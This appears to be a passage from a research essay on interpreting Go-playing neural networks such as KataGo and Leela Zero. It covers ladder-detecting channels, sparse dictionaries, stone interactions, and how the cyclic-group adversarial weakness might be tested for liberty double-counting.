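Replacing channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent for the next most important channel. Applied to the averages above, the 79.9 per cent effect would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7 to about 5.6 per cent. The replacement changes only 1,805 numbers, one for each of the 361 board points in each of the five blocks. Information can move at most two points per block, so it takes at least four blocks to get from the breaker to the ladder move in Du's example. Channel 118 differs sharply between the two boards by the fifth block, which is about as early as the architecture allows.

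However, channel 118 does not detect ladders. When Du removed the ladder by moving one of the attacker's stones, the policy changed completely but the channel hardly changed. The channel also covers only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Each of the other three directions appears to have a similar channel, which fits a network that shares weights across shifts but not rotations. Du's boards had ladders of only two starting lengths, because the network handled shorter and longer ones much worse.

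It is also unclear how channel 118 gets its information. Du found 154 combinations of channel and layer that help form it, but together they recovered only 31.5 per cent of the ladder effect, about two fifths of what channel 118 accounts for.

### Channels as a baseline

If a concept already has its own channel, an SAE can copy it by learning a feature whose direction is 1 for that channel and 0 for the other 255. The feature could pass every test of its meaning even though the dictionary had added nothing. Copies are easy to find by checking how much of a direction's squared length lies in one channel. In a direction of length 1, for example, an entry of 0.95 for channel 118 accounts for 90 per cent of the squared length. Counting the copies would show how much of a dictionary only repeats the channels.

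This is a practical concern, because the best channels in the Sokoban network outperformed the best SAE features. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* also reports that all the interpretable features its SAEs found were already embedded in the network. Poor reconstruction probably doesn't explain these results, since the selected SAEs accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance.

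Leela Zero has eight times as many channels, and Du explains only a few of them. The rest may well be mixed. Researchers could test this by repeating the blind ratings that Lin and colleagues collected for BT4, using random samples of Leela Zero's channels and of dictionary features.

Ladders would allow a more demanding comparison. A single dictionary feature would have to match the 79.9 per cent effect of channel 118, and preferably also respond to whether a ladder is present. A dictionary could also improve on the channels by explaining how the breaker information forms. Transcoder features would be a clear gain if they recovered more than 31.5 per cent of the effect with far fewer than 154 parts.

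### Interactions between stones

A different kind of sparse explanation exists for KataGo's value output. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, removed stones from a board in every combination and looked for sets of stones whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. They measured White's advantage, v, as the log odds of a White win according to KataGo. The interaction of a set of stones S is

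I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, and v(T) is the advantage when only the stones in T remain.

Suppose the advantage v is 0 without stones A and B, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone, and 1.5 with both. The interaction of A and B is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.7, the part of the advantage that exists only when both stones are present. Zhou and colleagues call this an AND interaction. They also use OR interactions, whose effect is present when at least one of the stones is. Two stones might produce an OR interaction if either could rescue the same group.

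The number of combinations doubles with each stone, so they analysed ten stones per board, five of each colour, and left the others in place. This required 1,024 versions of each board. In their first experiment, 80 to 85 per cent of the interactions had negligible effects. Many of the rest involved large sets of stones, which are unlikely to recur in other games. They traced these interactions to unbalanced boards, on which KataGo's estimate levels off because real games rarely contain far more stones of one colour. After they corrected for the imbalance, more than 90 per cent of the interactions on 50 boards had small effects. Explaining a board's value typically took 100 to 250 interactions.

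The method itself produces some of this sparsity. For each version of the board, it divides the advantage between AND and OR interactions, and can adjust the advantage by up to 0.38, in whatever way makes the interactions sparsest. An adjustment of 0.38 would raise the chance of winning an even position from 50 to 59 per cent. A good fit alone also shows little about KataGo, because AND interactions can reproduce any function of ten stones exactly.

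Zhou and colleagues then selected 50 combinations of stones with guidance from professional players and calculated how much each contributed to White's advantage. Some results made sense to the players. For example, adding a certain white stone to a shape lowered the shape's contribution, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other results confused them. In one game, a combination of three stones contributed 1.00 in White's favour, while another that shared two of those stones contributed 1.15 in Black's. Such cases may reflect Go knowledge that people lack, or they may be artefacts of boards with missing stones, and we can't tell which from the players' readings.

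An interaction directly measures the effect of particular stones on the output in one position, but it doesn't show where in the network that effect arises. A dictionary feature has a layer and a direction, and it can recur in millions of positions, but its effect on the output is unknown until someone changes the feature. The two could be used together. If removing a feature eliminated the interaction between stones A and B but left their separate effects intact, the feature would be a good candidate for how the network combines the two stones.

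### Easier and harder than chess

Go has only one kind of piece, so a point is empty or holds either the player's own stone or an opponent's. A dictionary therefore needs few features to represent what is on a point and can use more of its capacity for shapes, which recur all over the board. Du argues that Go rewards general methods more than chess does, where a pawn on d4 and a pawn on e4 make quite different positions. Each 19×19 board also gives a per-point dictionary 361 training vectors, compared with 64 from a chessboard, but a whole-board dictionary could need up to 361 copies of the same feature.

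The main difficulty is that many important facts belong to groups. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, share their liberties, and live or die together. A group can have any shape and span the whole board, so the vector at one stone encodes the group's number of liberties only if the network has added up contributions from the rest of the group. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) models a position as a network of groups and empty areas, with links that depend partly on liberties and partly on KataGo's forecasts of who will own each point. A per-point dictionary has no units for groups or areas. A feature for "this group has one liberty" would probably be active on all 30 stones of a large group, so large groups would dominate the feature's statistics.

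A program can easily count literal liberties, but that count may be the wrong rule for testing a feature. David Wu, KataGo's developer, commented on Du's post that he would expect a network to track "fighting liberties", the number of moves a capture would really take. A group with two literal liberties can have three fighting liberties if the opponent must first play a preparatory move. The number can also depend on which opposing group the group is racing against. A feature that tracked fighting liberties accurately would do badly in a test based on literal ones.

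Wu recommends starting with eyes instead. An eye is an empty space enclosed by a group, and a group with two eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both. The network only has to count to two, so a rule for eyes should be easier to write and check.

Attention can connect distant stones directly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) shows attention maps from a Go network that combines convolutions with transformer blocks. One map highlights living white stones across the board, and another highlights three stones in a ladder and the distant stone they could connect to. These maps come from two selected games. A sparse attention dictionary like the one for BT4 might identify what information the network collects from those stones.

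### The cyclic-group weakness

Superhuman Go engines can lose to very weak play when one of their large groups closes into a ring. The attacker builds a small group, lets the engine surround it, and then surrounds the engine's ring from outside. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the engine has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Tony Wang and colleagues discovered the attack by training an adversary against KataGo. Amateurs can beat this adversary, but it won 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. A human expert has also used the strategy successfully.

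Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Convolutions pass information only between neighbouring points, so a network might count liberties by passing subtotals from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the subtotals can travel all the way round, and the network then counts the same liberties again. If a ring of 20 stones has two liberties, the network might count four after one extra circuit and six after another. At one step per convolution, a 40-block network has enough steps for four circuits of this ring.

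The best evidence for this is that the error disappeared when Wu edited the board to break the ring, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also badly misjudged the ring positions he tried. He estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training would do little to correct the mistake. He was more than 70 per cent confident in the general idea but had no direct confirmation from inside a network. In his comment on Du's post, he suggests that the same thing may happen with eyes, so that a ring with one eye, counted twice, would look permanently safe.

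Transformers don't depend on passing information between neighbours, but they have the same weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a 16-layer transformer that reached top human strength with search. The original adversary, without further training, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer searched 512 positions per move. An adversary trained against the transformer won 78 per cent, even though the transformer searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause. Double counting could still be the cause, since a transformer might also learn to add up liberties in a way that fails on rings.

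Extra training helped only partly. KataGo began to include ring positions in its self-play in December 2022, but a new adversary still won 56 per cent of games against a version from May 2024, even when that version searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a network for nine rounds against successive adversaries. It learned to beat them, but when searching 512 positions per move it lost 81 per cent of games to a new adversary trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing power.

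They describe these engines as failing to represent cyclic shapes, but they infer this from how the engines play. The network might represent these shapes correctly but fail to use that information, much as T82 can represent a winning sacrifice and still choose a quiet move. A dictionary could help distinguish these cases.

### What would count as an answer

A researcher could train a dictionary on an affected network and look for features that track liberties, fighting liberties or eyes on ordinary groups. The training set would need extra ring positions, because a random sample would contain almost none. The features should predict these quantities better than the best single channel does.

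The next step would be to compare each ring with a version of the board edited to break the ring without changing the real danger. If Wu's explanation is right, the counting feature should be too strong on the closed ring and about right on the broken one. In a convolutional network, the excess should appear only after enough layers for information to travel around the ring, so it should appear in later layers for larger rings.

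Finally, the researcher would reduce the feature on the closed ring to its strength on the broken one. Suppose the network gives its own side a 95 per cent chance of winning with the closed ring and 10 per cent with the broken one. If the change lowers the 95 per cent to 40, it has removed about 65 per cent of the error in log odds. It would be strong evidence that overcounting causes the mistake if the effect were this large across many rings and much larger than the effect of equally large changes to random features. The correction should also work on the kinds of rings that newer adversaries build.

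If the count were correct on closed rings but the value was still wrong, the fault would lie in how later layers use the count. Finding no counting feature in the dictionary would be much less conclusive, because the count might be in the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Comparing KataGo networks from before and after December 2022 would also help, because a ring feature found only in the later networks would show what the extra training added. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo has since released a transformer network, so the same test could compare both designs within one project.
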